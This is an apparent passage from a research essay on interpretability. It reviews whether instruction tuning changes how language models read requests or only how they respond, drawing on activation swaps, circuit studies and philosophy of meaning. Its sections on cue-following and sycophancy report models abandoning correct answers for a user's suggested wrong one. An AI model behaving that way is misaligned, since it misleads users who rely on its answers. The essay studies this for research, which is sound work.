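The absolute values of C are hard to interpret. In Llama, C was negative for all three models with familiar instructions and for two of the three with codes. A negative value means that the tuned late layers helped more on the base model's states than on the tuned model's states. Perhaps the tuned early layers already favoured the right token so strongly that the late layers added less.

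No threshold value of C separates models that have learned a new reading from those that haven't. Llama had a C of −2.5 with a code it had certainly learned, while Qwen had +0.4 with an instruction it probably understood from the start. Only the difference in C between matched versions is informative, and released models have no matched version. The average of +1.68 for instruction tuning therefore doesn't show that it teaches new readings, though it is evidence against the idea that tuning changes only the late layers.

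The size of the difference depends partly on the choice of t⁻. Zhou first used the base model's top-ranked alternative after each version's own prompt. The two versions then had the same alternative in only 2 of 468 cases, so Zhou switched to one shared alternative before combining the results. When C was calculated from the logit of t⁺ alone, the codes raised it by 4.13 in Llama, almost as much as before, but by only 2.15 in Qwen (confidence interval 0.06 to 5.05).

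The hybrids are also artificial, because neither model normally runs its late layers on the other's early states. Some of C might therefore come from a mismatch between the two. Zhou tested for the simplest kind of mismatch by rotating one model's states to fit the other's. This barely changed the average C for the five pairs (1.61 before and 1.62 after), but a rotation can't correct every mismatch.

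The first disagreement is also an unusual position, because the models clearly differ there. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. The test measures the choice of one token, or in one extension a fixed continuation of up to eight tokens, so it provides little evidence about how a hybrid would write a whole reply.

*Represented but misread* shows that a hybrid can score outside the range of the two models it came from. It combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and measured how well each hybrid distinguished human from AI texts. On textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a d' of +0.43 and the SFT version −0.04, but a hybrid with only the first layer from the SFT version scored +0.73. Of 18 Apertus hybrids, 6 fell reliably outside the range of their two source models. None did on a control task about whether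 statements were true, but both source models were well above chance on that task, which makes small disturbances less likely to reorder the items.

### Do early layers interpret and late layers respond?

Some evidence suggests that understanding and response happen at different depths. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, cite earlier work suggesting that early layers parse the input and late layers find the next token. They also compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. At each layer, they found the ten texts whose final states were closest to that of a given text, then checked how many of those neighbours the two versions shared. The versions were similar at every depth on ordinary web text, but much less similar in the late layers on prompts that test instruction following.

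This is what we would expect if tuning mainly changed the response to instructions. But it is a correlation in one pair of models, and a small early change in how the model interprets an instruction could grow as later layers act on it, becoming visible only in the late layers. The measurements also came from the last token of each prompt, where the late layers are about to produce the response, so they don't rule out differences in earlier layers at other tokens.

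Zhou's results don't show a sharp boundary either. Averaged over the five pairs, C was +1.67 with the boundary at 40% of the model's depth, +1.80 at 50%, +1.15 at 80% and +0.34 at the final layer. If interpretation ended at one layer, C might change suddenly there. The gradual decline is weak evidence against such a layer, because moving the boundary up also leaves fewer late layers to replace.

Other studies find important changes in lower layers. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, moved states from a tuned Llama 3.2 1B into its base version, one layer at a time, and measured how much more the base version then favoured the better of two responses. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16, and early and late layers had little effect. The study used only 80 pairs of responses. In a separate regression, layer 8 was the only layer where the distance between the two models'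 states predicted the effect, but larger distances went with smaller gains, which is odd if the changes at that layer produced the preference.

A middle layer may also look important just because it collects changes made in earlier layers, since replacing its state carries over everything those layers contributed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, addressed this problem by moving tuned weights, instead of states, into the base model. For each instruction, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas, they found a direction that separated the tuned model's states with the instruction from its states without it. They then replaced one component's weights at a time and measured how much closer the base model's state came to that direction.

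In Llama 3.2 3B, swapping states pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while swapping weights pointed to individual neurons in the shallow layers. Restoring the tuned heads alone recovered little of the model's ability to follow the instruction to write in capitals, while restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more. The researchers conclude that shallow neurons start the instruction signal, middle-layer heads gather and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into output.

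This doesn't clearly show that tuning changes how the model understands instructions, because the shallow neurons could contribute to either understanding an instruction or being inclined to follow it. The researchers chose the layer for each direction by checking where adding it best made the base model comply, so the direction may represent that inclination as much as understanding. The method also worked for only six kinds of instruction, because the directions for the others in the same test set were too weak.

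Two studies of attention also found changes well below the top layers. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), swapping middle-layer attention patterns between checkpoints transferred much of the behaviour. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), tuning more than doubled the effect of the early attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion.

### Position in the prompt as well as depth

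The layer swaps in *Represented but misread* are the most direct evidence against using layer depth to separate reading from responding. For Apertus and the textbook summaries, swapping the first 8 of 32 layers gives four values of d' that can be arranged like Zhou's cells.

| | Base layers above | SFT layers above |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 layers from the base model | +0.43 | +0.59 |
| First 8 layers from the SFT model | −0.50 | −0.04 |

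The SFT model's early layers made the judgment worse with either set of upper layers, while its upper layers made it slightly better. Probes for authorship, applied at the tokens of the text itself, worked almost as well across checkpoints as within them. This is evidence against the conclusion that SFT damaged the model's reading of the texts, which would follow from the swap results if early layers handled only reading and late layers handled only responding.

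Swapping states at only some tokens explains this. At layer 16, giving the base model the SFT model's states for the text had no effect on its judgments. Giving it the states for the question and answer cue after the text lowered d' from +0.43 to −0.42, a larger drop than SFT caused. Much of what the early layers changed was therefore how the model used the text to answer the question. In the lower layers of Apertus, the states for the text also carried part of the difference.

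This may still be a change in instruction understanding, because the question is the request and the text is only what it asks about. *Represented but misread* speculates that a tuned model may interpret "written by a human" differently from its base model, but the results don't establish this. Where the study could separate the question's tokens from the answer cue and the final position, the question's tokens carried less of the difference.

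A second task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," gave a clearer example of changed understanding. SFT greatly improved these judgments in both OLMo 2 and Apertus, and the layer swaps showed that most of the improvement came from layers 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, moving only the statement's states at layer 12 from the SFT model into the base model raised the base model's d' from 0.34 to 2.59, close to the SFT model's 3.09, even though every later layer and every other token's state still came from the base model.

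This looks like the second row of the worked example, in which an early change works alone. SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the new representation. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so it didn't depend on the model processing the question first. Apertus made the same gain at the same stage of training, but evidently in a different way. The same swap transferred at most 23% of the improvement, and most of it came from the tokens after the statement.

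The method could help with the main weakness of the second-use test, which is that training may also change the policy for the second response. Researchers could move the tuned model's states for "Can you make this shorter?" into the base model and then ask it whether the user wants a rewrite or an answer. The base model's weights would process the question and produce the reply, so tuning couldn't have changed that part of the policy. If the reply moved towards "a rewrite", and swaps from unrelated requests had no such effect, the tuned states would probably carry a different reading of the request. If the reply didn't move, the result would be harder to interpret, because the base model might be unable to use the tuned states.

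### Exchanges between two stages of post-training

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, exchanged states between the SFT and final versions of OLMo 3 7B Instruct. One version (the writer) produced the states up to a chosen layer, and either the same version or the other (the reader) ran the layers above it. If training after SFT had changed both how the model writes some information and how it reads it, a writer and reader from the same version should work better than a mixed pair.

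The information was the carry in addition, such as the 1 passed to the tens column in 17 + 25. The two problems in each pair differed in whether a particular column received a carry. While the model worked through one problem, Dalton replaced its states at the eight tokens before that column's calculation with states from the other problem. The table shows how far swaps at layer 27 of 32 moved the reader towards the digit that the other problem's carry value would produce, on the same scale as Zhou's margin.

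| | SFT version reads | Final version reads |
|---|---|---|
| SFT version writes | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Final version writes | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Early and late layers from the same version worked no better together than layers from different versions. The interaction was −0.03 (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.03), and it was also close to zero at layer 28. The swap therefore gave no sign that tuning changed the early layers' output and the late layers adapted to it.

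This is weak evidence that no such change occurred. The table rests on only 15 pairs of problems. On 64 more carefully controlled pairs, the swap had almost no effect within either version and never produced the full answer that the other carry predicts. The method may have missed how the model handles carries. A carry is also an intermediate result in a calculation, so a stable code for carries wouldn't show that the model's reading of instructions was stable.

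Dalton also swapped the two versions' written reasoning on 100 addition problems, giving each version the other's worked solution just before it gave its final answer. The SFT version was right 89% of the time with its own reasoning and 96% with the final version's. The final version was right 95% of the time with its own reasoning and 91% with the SFT version's. Later training seems to have made the written reasoning more useful, with no clear change in how well a model uses it. Because both versions normally take text as input, this swap avoids the artificial states that layer swaps create. However, it can reveal a change in instruction understanding only if the model writes its interpretation and acts on what it wrote.

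## Whether tuning rebuilds circuits or reuses them

Layer swaps can show roughly where tuning had its effect, but not whether a tuned model does a task with the same components as its base model. To find out, researchers compare individual attention heads before and after tuning. At each token position, a head computes a query vector, which determines what information it fetches. The head compares this query with a key from each position up to that point and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It uses these weights to average the values from those positions, then adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. Training can change where a head fetches information from, what it writes, or both.

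A circuit is a set of attention heads and other components that together produce some behaviour. After tuning, the same heads may still produce the behaviour but with different strengths, a change called gating. If a largely different set of heads now produces it, tuning has rewired the circuit.

### What gating and rewiring imply

*Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) describes a form of tuning that can only gate. It gives each head i a single adjustable number g_i. If h is the residual stream before a layer's attention and o_i is what head i would normally add to it, the tuned model computes

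h + Σ_i g_i · o_i.

A value of 1 leaves a head as it was, and a value of 0 switches it off. Gating changes nothing inside the heads, but it does change the residual stream that heads in later layers receive, so they may attend to different tokens. Gating alone can therefore change what a model computes about a request.

For "Can you make this shorter?", both gating and rewiring could change either the reading or the response policy.

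| | Changed reading | Changed response policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | An existing head that marks "Can you" as a request gains influence over how later layers interpret the message | An existing head that turns a request into a rewrite has a stronger effect on the output |
| Rewiring | A different set of heads works out what "Can you" is asking for | The same reading now feeds a different set of heads, which produce the rewrite |

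Finding that a model uses the same heads before and after tuning therefore doesn't show that it interprets requests the same way. We also need to know what those heads do.

Early studies mostly found reuse. *Many Biases, One Circuit* cites three from 2024. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities in a text. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning can add a thin wrapper around abilities that stay intact. In a case study on toxic text, Lee and colleagues found that DPO bypassed a pretrained ability and left it in place. A bypass doesn't fit well as either rebuilding or reuse, because the old circuit survives but no longer determines the output.

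The amount of reuse may also depend on the kind of training. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), RL preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit than SFT did, measured when each was at its best on the new task. SFT concentrated the new behaviour in a small group of heads, while RL made smaller changes across many. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't separate the effects of SFT and RL, because most assistants have been through both.

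### Instruction vectors in OLMo 2

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for the point at which a model has represented an instruction but not yet applied it. They used the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B parameters. Some tasks came in pairs that applied different instructions to the same word, such as asking for an adjective's comparative form in one and its antonym in the other.

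Bigoulaeva and colleagues first ran the model on an instruction followed by a word and saved its states at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. They call these states instruction vectors. They then ran the model on the word alone, with a filler token in place of the instruction, and inserted the saved states at the filler. If the right answer moved up the model's ranking of next tokens, the states at that one token must have carried usable information about the instruction. The right answer moved up at all three stages of training.

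Combining states from two or more layers generally helped more than their separate effects would add up to, so testing one layer at a time may miss much of what instruction vectors do. The evidence is a little untidy because some of the reported significance tests pair a layer with itself.

The researchers also wrote 200 versions of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the vector. The probe was over 98% accurate for both the base model and the tuned ones, so the base model distinguishes these instructions before any post-training. That is a modest result, though, because instructions about animals and adjectives use different words, and a probe could rely on the vocabulary.

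Bigoulaeva and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that instruction vectors select which later circuit will handle the task and gain this ability only through tuning. To test this in the 1B models, they traced routes information could take from the end of the instruction to the output. They followed each head only to the one or two tokens it attended to most, kept the routes that placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens, and recorded which heads took part.

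The table shows how similar the active heads were for the comparative and antonym instructions, measured at the end of the instruction. A value of 1 means the same heads were active for both. In each cell, the first number comes from following one token per head and the second from following two.

| | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.58 |
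| SFT | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| DPO | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.29 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.83 |

In the early layers, both instructions mostly use the same heads. In layers 6 to 9, the tuned models' heads differ more between the two tasks than the base model's do, as the claim predicts. The last six layers fit the claim less well, because with two tokens per head, the base model's heads differ more than the tuned models' do. This suggests that some selection happens without tuning.

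The insertion experiment also raises doubts because, in the 1B models, the best combination of three layers helped the base model about as much as the tuned ones on three of the four paired tasks, and more on the fourth. In the 7B models, the tuned versions gained more than the base model. The tracing method doesn't alter anything in the model, so it can't show that the vector causes the choice of heads.

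If the claim is right, the base model already has a usable representation of what the instruction asks for, and tuning lets this representation determine what the later layers do. For OLMo 2, I would say more cautiously that tuning seems to change how middle layers use an instruction, and that the base model already had some ability to use it.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, October 2026) points the same way. It compared seven base models with their tuned versions. For each model, Xu computed a steering direction that led from requests such as "Explain [concept] technically" to requests to explain it with an analogy. Adding this direction made the tuned models use more analogies. The direction also existed in every base model, but adding it did little in the three Gemma 2 base models, whose best overall scores were 1.36 to 1.88 out of 5, compared with 3.52 to 3.90 for the tuned versions.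 The Qwen2.5 14B base model scored 3.05, almost as high as its tuned version at 3.14. Qwen's pretraining had included instruction data, so Xu concludes that exposure to instructions makes such directions usable.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Subtracting the averages for two differently worded sets of prompts will nearly always give some direction, whether or not the model uses it. The overall score also includes how well a response answers the question, and the Gemma base models hardly answered questions, so they would have scored badly even if steering had filled their text with analogies.

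### When a prompt contradicts what the model knows

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models on prompts that state a falsehood. One prompt contains the sentence "The name of the capital city of Russia is Tokyo" and then repeats it up to "is". The model can continue with "Tokyo", following the prompt, or with "Moscow", following what it learned in pretraining. In a second version, the falsehood comes in a short passage stating that the Russian government's website lists Tokyo as the capital.

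The base and tuned versions of each model received exactly the same tokens, without a chat template.

| | Follows one-line falsehood (base → tuned) | Follows passage (base → tuned) | Overlap of important heads | Overlap of important connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100.0% → 87.8% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

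The researchers ranked the heads' importance by how much a small change in each head's output would move the model between the two answers, then compared the top ten in the base model with the top ten in the tuned one. The overlap is the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so sharing nine of ten gives 9/11, or 0.82, and sharing eight gives 0.67. The table shows the average of two overlaps, one for heads that favour the prompt's answer and one for heads that favour the stored answer.

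Pandere and colleagues decided beforehand that an overlap above 0.6 would count as gating and one below 0.3 as rewiring. All three models meet the threshold for gating, but Qwen barely does, and its overlap for heads that favour the stored answer was only 0.54. Two random lists of ten heads would share almost nothing, so even 0.54 is far above chance.

The connections between components changed more than the heads did, as Wang and colleagues (2025) had found for arithmetic. Under the researchers' rule, evidence about connections could refine a finding of gating but not overturn it. Someone who thinks of a circuit mainly as its connections could reasonably call Qwen a case of partial rewiring. The overlap also depends on how many connections are counted. For Qwen, it was 0.67 for the top 10, 0.39 for the top 50 and 0.35 for the top 1,000.

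An intervention gives better evidence that the tuned model relies on the same heads as the base model. Replacing the outputs of Gemma's five main prompt-following heads with their averages lowered the rate of following the falsehood almost to zero in both models, a drop of 83 percentage points in the base model and 34 in the tuned one. The effects were smaller in Llama and Qwen, but in all six models they exceeded the effect of any of ten random sets of five heads. The heads that favour the stored answer had weaker effects, which in Llama were no larger than those of some random sets.

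In a second, less successful check, the researchers used activation patching to test whether their quick way of scoring heads ranked them correctly. The two rankings agreed in direction in all six models, but the agreement was not significant in any of them.

None of this directly shows gating, because no one tested whether changing the strength of these heads turns a base model into something like its tuned version. The heads' roles hardly changed, and the average shift towards the stored answer was tiny in Llama and Gemma and went slightly the other way in Qwen. Small changes across many heads may add up, or the same heads may receive different inputs because earlier layers now process the false sentence differently.

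The change in behaviour can be described as a change in either reading or policy. A base model may follow the falsehood because repeating a sentence is a likely way to continue a document. A tuned model might read the text in a new way, as a factual question with an error in it, or it might read the text as before but give less weight to an unsupported claim.

Pandere and colleagues emphasise that the difference nearly disappears with the longer passage. They conclude that tuning makes models sceptical of terse contradictions but not of coherent ones. However, the longer passages also repeat the falsehood several times and end with a question, so coherence may not explain the result.

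Percentages can also hide a moderate loss of trust when the passage is present, because every base model was already following the falsehood in at least 98% of cases, close to the ceiling. Measured in odds, tuning made Llama less likely to follow the one-line falsehood by a factor of about 5.8, from 2.1 to 0.36, and less likely to follow it with the passage by a factor of 2.8, from 58 to 21. For Qwen, tuning cut the odds more with the passage than without it. A general reduction in how much the models rely on the prompt could therefore explain a good part of the pattern, without any special sensitivity to how the falsehood is written.

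### Misleading cues and the heads behind them

*Many Biases, One Circuit* follows a similar conflict through the stages of post-training. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, or an irrelevant fact about the wrong option. In the paper's terms, a model caves when it switches from the right answer to the cued one.

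In three tuned models, eight heads were largely responsible for the switches across four types of cue. Resetting these heads to the outputs they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen2.5 14B, the effect was spread over more heads. The same heads mattered much less outside multiple choice. In a test with free-form answers, resetting them reversed 16% of the switches in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama 3.1 8B, where resetting random heads reversed almost as many.

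If tuning had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their base-model weights should reduce it. The researchers copied the query and output weights of six such heads from base Llama 3.1 8B into the SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B. The tuned model then chose the cued wrong option 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before.

The copied heads still received their input from the tuned model's other layers, so this result only rules out a change in those weights. Copying from the tuned model into the base model is more revealing. Copying just the feed-forward parts of the first two layers, which process each token separately, raised the base model's rate of choosing the cued option in chat format from 21% to 57%. Its accuracy without a cue also rose, from 3% to 22%.

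In plain text, most of the base models followed cues readily, and tuning made four of the six follow them significantly less. In chat format, most base models barely answered the questions. Fine-tuning base Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, raised its rate of choosing the cued option in that format to between 86% and 94%. The full SFT version, trained on 939,000 examples, reached 80%. Resetting the eight heads found earlier in Meta's tuned Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the switches in these lightly trained models, so the training seems to have brought existing heads into use.

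Changing the context alone produced part of the effect. Eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised the untrained model's rate of caving from 22% to 69%. The researchers then removed the user and assistant markers from the same dialogue. On the 41 items that the model answered correctly without a cue in both versions, it caved in 46% of cases with the markers and in none without them.

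So some of this change may be in how the model interprets the situation. On this account, after a few examples or a few turns of dialogue, the model treats a chat message as a question it should answer and applies a habit it already had in plain text, so its policy towards cues hardly needed to change. But the training could also have linked chat format directly to answering, without anything we would want to call an interpretation.

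### Exchanging attention between checkpoints

The last stage of training gives a cleaner comparison, because the DPO and RL checkpoints answer questions in the same chat format. Susceptibility is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option. It rose from the DPO checkpoint to the final RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them significant. The exception was Tulu 3 70B, where RL had hardly changed the weights.

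To see whether changed attention explained the rise, they ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded the weights that every head gave to every position. They then ran one checkpoint again with the other's attention weights in six middle layers. Everything else, including what the heads wrote, still came from the first checkpoint. With S for susceptibility, they measured the share of the difference that the exchange moved as

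M = (S_exchanged − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own).

M is the share of the gap between the two checkpoints that borrowed attention closes. Suppose a cue raises the wrong option's probability by 0.30 in the DPO checkpoint and by 0.36 in the RL one. If the increase in the DPO checkpoint becomes 0.34 when it uses the RL checkpoint's attention, M is 0.04/0.06, or about 67%. On new questions with suggested answers, M was 72% and 73% in the two directions for Tulu 3 8B, and 61% and 62% for OLMo 2 7B. Answers without a cue stayed correct.

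These percentages describe a small difference. In an earlier run on questions of this kind, the two checkpoints differed by about 0.06 in both models. The exchange used 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo.

The first set of controls failed in Tulu. A rule fixed in advance required the six middle layers to move more than twice as much as any control set. But two random sets moved 63% to 74%, as much as the middle layers did. Both included layer 17, which contains the head with the largest role in passing the cue on to the answer. For each model, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets that excluded layer 17 and the other layers already implicated. All of them moved less than 30%.

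Excluding layer 17 is reasonable because it is part of the circuit under study. But the researchers noticed its role only after the first controls had failed, and they tested the explanation on the same questions. For Tulu, it is safer to conclude that the change runs through a region of middle layers that includes layer 17, not through the original six layers alone.

On two new types of cue, the exchange moved 48% to 78% of the difference in three of four cases, and in the fourth there was no clear difference to move. One control in Tulu reached 47% in these tests, above the preset limit of 30%. In another test, the researchers scaled each checkpoint's attention to the cue until it matched the other's. The preset rule required this to move at least 60% of the difference in every case, but in one case it moved 51%. The researchers list all 13 preset rules that the study did not meet, including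 these two. They kept the rules in a project log without outside timestamps, so readers cannot independently check the dates.

The failures cast more doubt on exactly which layers matter than on whether attention matters. Borrowed attention shifted susceptibility as expected in both models and in both directions, and none of the 40 cleaner control sets shifted it nearly as much.

### Whether changed attention is a changed reading

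Attention determines which parts of a prompt influence the rest of the computation. If tuning changes that, the change happens before the model's answer is determined, so it can't be only a change in which words the model tends to produce. Of the changes found in these circuit studies, a change in attention is the best candidate for a change that isn't purely in the response.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* supports this view. In tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a user's stated opinion began to affect the state at the prompt's last token around layer 12, while the model fetched its answer only from layer 17 onwards. Mostly the same heads carried the opinion when the user described the answer, for example as the lightest and most abundant element, instead of giving its letter, so the heads weren't just copying a letter.

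Tuning more than doubled the effect of these early heads but barely changed the effect of the ten strongest answer-fetching heads. It thus seems to have made the model take in the opinion more strongly without changing how it retrieves the answer. However, the tuned model still had its chat template in this comparison, so format may explain part of the difference.

But a model can take in more of the user's opinion without interpreting the request differently. Both versions of the model represent which option the user favours. A person who becomes more deferential may understand "I think it's B, but what do you say?" as before and give B more weight. The same shift in a model would be a change in coupling. Its reading would have changed if it now took the message as a request for agreement instead of the right answer.

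An experiment on one model, Gemma 2 2B, suggests that attention acts more like a weight on the cue, setting how much it influences the answer. Reducing attention to the cue to a tenth removed 75% of the caving that wrong cues caused and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues added. The reduction did not make the model better at judging what the user meant or whether the user was right.

Attention to the cue doesn't always increase during RL, either. Tulu and OLMo both became more susceptible to the cue, but the heads that attended most to the cued option's letter gave slightly more weight to the cue's text after RL in Tulu and slightly less in OLMo. The letter also appears elsewhere in the prompt, and these heads may attend to it partly because the model is already about to choose that option.

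The researchers also transferred the parts of attention separately, which helps to locate the change. Queries determine what information a position fetches, while keys and values depend on how the model has processed the tokens that supply it.

| Borrowed from the other checkpoint | Tulu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention pattern | 72–73% | 61–62% |
| Queries | 46–50% | 54–57% |
| Keys | 35–45% | 22–24% |
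| Values | 33–38% | 21–28% |

Queries moved the largest share in both models. This suggests that RL changed what the model looks for in the user's message more than how it represents the message, since we might expect a change in representation to show up mainly in keys and values. However, queries also depend on all the model's earlier computation. The researchers had expected borrowed values to move less than 30%, so the result for Tulu was another failed prediction, and it leaves some room for a change in how Tulu represents the prompt.

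Researchers could combine the exchange with the second-use test by running the DPO checkpoint with the borrowed attention and asking it whether the user wanted confirmation or an independent answer.

One result comes close to separating a change in how a model reads a prompt from a change in how much weight it gives to cues. The researchers averaged the difference between the DPO and RL checkpoints' queries at the last prompt token over one set of questions, then added that average to every prompt in another set. In Tulu, this fixed shift moved 50% to 51% of the difference in susceptibility, about as much as transferring the queries for each prompt individually. A shift that is the same for every prompt can't contain a new interpretation of any particular message, so this part of the change in Tulu looks like a general tendency to give cues more weight. In OLMo, the fixed shift moved only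 23% to 24%, less than half as much as the full queries. More of the change in OLMo therefore depends on the individual prompt, which makes a changed reading harder to rule out.

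## Where the distinction may dissolve

Using another checkpoint's attention in a model changed how much a user's opinion swayed its response. It remained unclear whether the model now interpreted the message differently or only gave part of it more weight. Better experiments might settle such cases, but some may have no answer, because nothing about the model makes one description right and the other wrong.

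The distinction may dissolve for four reasons, which concern how internal states get their meaning, how interpreters assign meaning to behaviour, how many algorithms fit the same network, and how much of its interpretation a reasoning model writes down. Most of the philosophers and researchers who raised them were not thinking about post-training, so applying their arguments here takes some extra steps.

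### Meaning that depends on use

Defining a model's reading of a request as whatever information its states carry about that request leaves no room for misreading. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. This person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, yet at first the person reaches left for things on the right. It seems natural to call this a misrepresentation, but the error appears only when we consider how the person uses the information.

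Many philosophers tie meaning to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories in which what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A system's function is usually what natural selection or a similar process favoured it for doing. *Teleosemantics* explains Ruth Millikan's version with monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. On her account, the monkeys that respond to a call are its consumers, and they determine what it means. The leopard alarm means "leopard" because running into a tree is the appropriate response when a leopard is near.

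On a consumer-based theory of meaning, what a language model's internal state means depends on how later layers use it. Suppose the later layers used to turn the state at the end of "Can you make this shorter?" into an answer, and tuning makes them turn it into a rewritten paragraph. The state's numerical values stay the same, but on this theory its meaning changes from "the user has a question" to "the user wants a rewrite." The tuning would then have changed how the model understands the instruction, even though it seemed to change only the response policy.

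A network could have meaningful states without an evolutionary history. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is enough like selection to meet the requirement for such a history. Nicholas Shea's theory requires less. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea allows that a creature that had just come into existence, with no ancestors, could acquire meaningful states by learning from feedback and developing stable patterns of success and failure.

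But the argument applies only when tuning redirects a state to a different kind of response, which gives the state a new meaning. A nervous monkey that runs up a tree at the faintest leopard alarm still responds appropriately to a leopard, so the alarm keeps its meaning. Similarly, a model that starts refusing on weaker evidence of harm still responds appropriately to harmful requests. Use-based theories can therefore accept that tuning changed a threshold, or the strength of a coupling, without changing the reading.

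Even then, other parts of the model may still use the state. Steering along a harmfulness direction affected both refusals and answers to a question about harm. If tuning removed the state's effect on refusals but not its effect on those answers, the state would still have a use connected to harm. A use-based theory of meaning would need a rule for weighing the two uses, and someone applying it could reasonably conclude that the state had kept its meaning.

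On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Shea also connects correct representation with success. Yetman rejects that connection because a traveller whose map has a reversed compass rose reliably gets lost but still has a map.

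This reply works well when the new behaviour still depends on the feature, as the traveller's wrong turns depend on the streets. It doesn't help much if tuning puts the state to an unrelated use. In Yetman's example, someone who can use a map only to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting what the map shows.

### Assigning meaning, belief and preference together

W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker without already knowing the speaker's language. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on. Which sentences people accept as true depends on what their words mean and what they believe, and what they do also depends on what they want. The interpreter has to work out meanings, beliefs and desires together, and can often offset a change in one by adjusting another.

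Suppose a model starts refusing to answer "How do I kill a stuck process?" It may now take "kill" to refer to violence. It may understand the word but now believe that stopping a process is dangerous. Or its understanding and beliefs may be unchanged, but it now puts more weight on avoiding risk. The second case is hard to classify as a change in either reading or response policy. The model understands every word, but its false belief still changes its reading, because a reading includes whether the request is harmful.

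Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar trade-off between rewards and planners, and showed that the correct pair can't be identified from behaviour alone. Quine's conclusion goes further. As *Concept Alignment* (2024) summarises his view, translation, meaning and reference are indeterminate. There may therefore be no correct answer to identify.

Researchers have more evidence than Davidson's interpreter. David Lewis's version of radical interpretation lets the interpreter use physical facts, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* lists what these would include for a neural network: its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Using these facts is a good answer to an argument that starts from behaviour alone, but it wouldn't have persuaded Quine, who thought that even a complete physical description would leave translation unsettled.

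A more useful requirement of Davidson's, explained in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), is that an interpretation must reveal the compositional structure of the language. It therefore can't give "kill" a special meaning in just one sentence. If the model now takes "kill" to refer to violence, it should also misread "The frost killed my tomatoes". If it instead has a false belief about processes, it should keep refusing when "kill" is replaced with "stop".

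An interpreter could keep either hypothesis by assuming further changes elsewhere. But someone comparing two versions of a model can start from the interpretation that worked for the first and look for the smallest revision that fits the second. Two revisions may tie, or people may disagree about which is smallest. In those cases the holist could be right that no fact decides between the hypotheses, but this is a much weaker claim than that no fact ever does.

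### Many algorithms for one network

A transformer applies the same kind of layer from beginning to end, and nothing in its design marks where interpretation stops and action starts. Researchers might still show that a network implements an algorithm with a separate step for each. The usual standard for such claims is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend as an account of what it means to implement a computation. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions. For every intervention i that ω covers, the two routes must agree:

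τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

For example, H might first set a variable to "rewrite" or "question" and then choose a response. If the network implements H, replacing the matching part of its state should have the same effect as changing that variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this standard is far too easy to meet if researchers may use any one-to-one map, however complicated, to find the algorithm's variables in the network's states. Any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

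- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- different inputs always produce different states at every layer;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from real inputs. Roughly, it holds because each state identifies the input that produced it, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would output and return a state that gives the same output.

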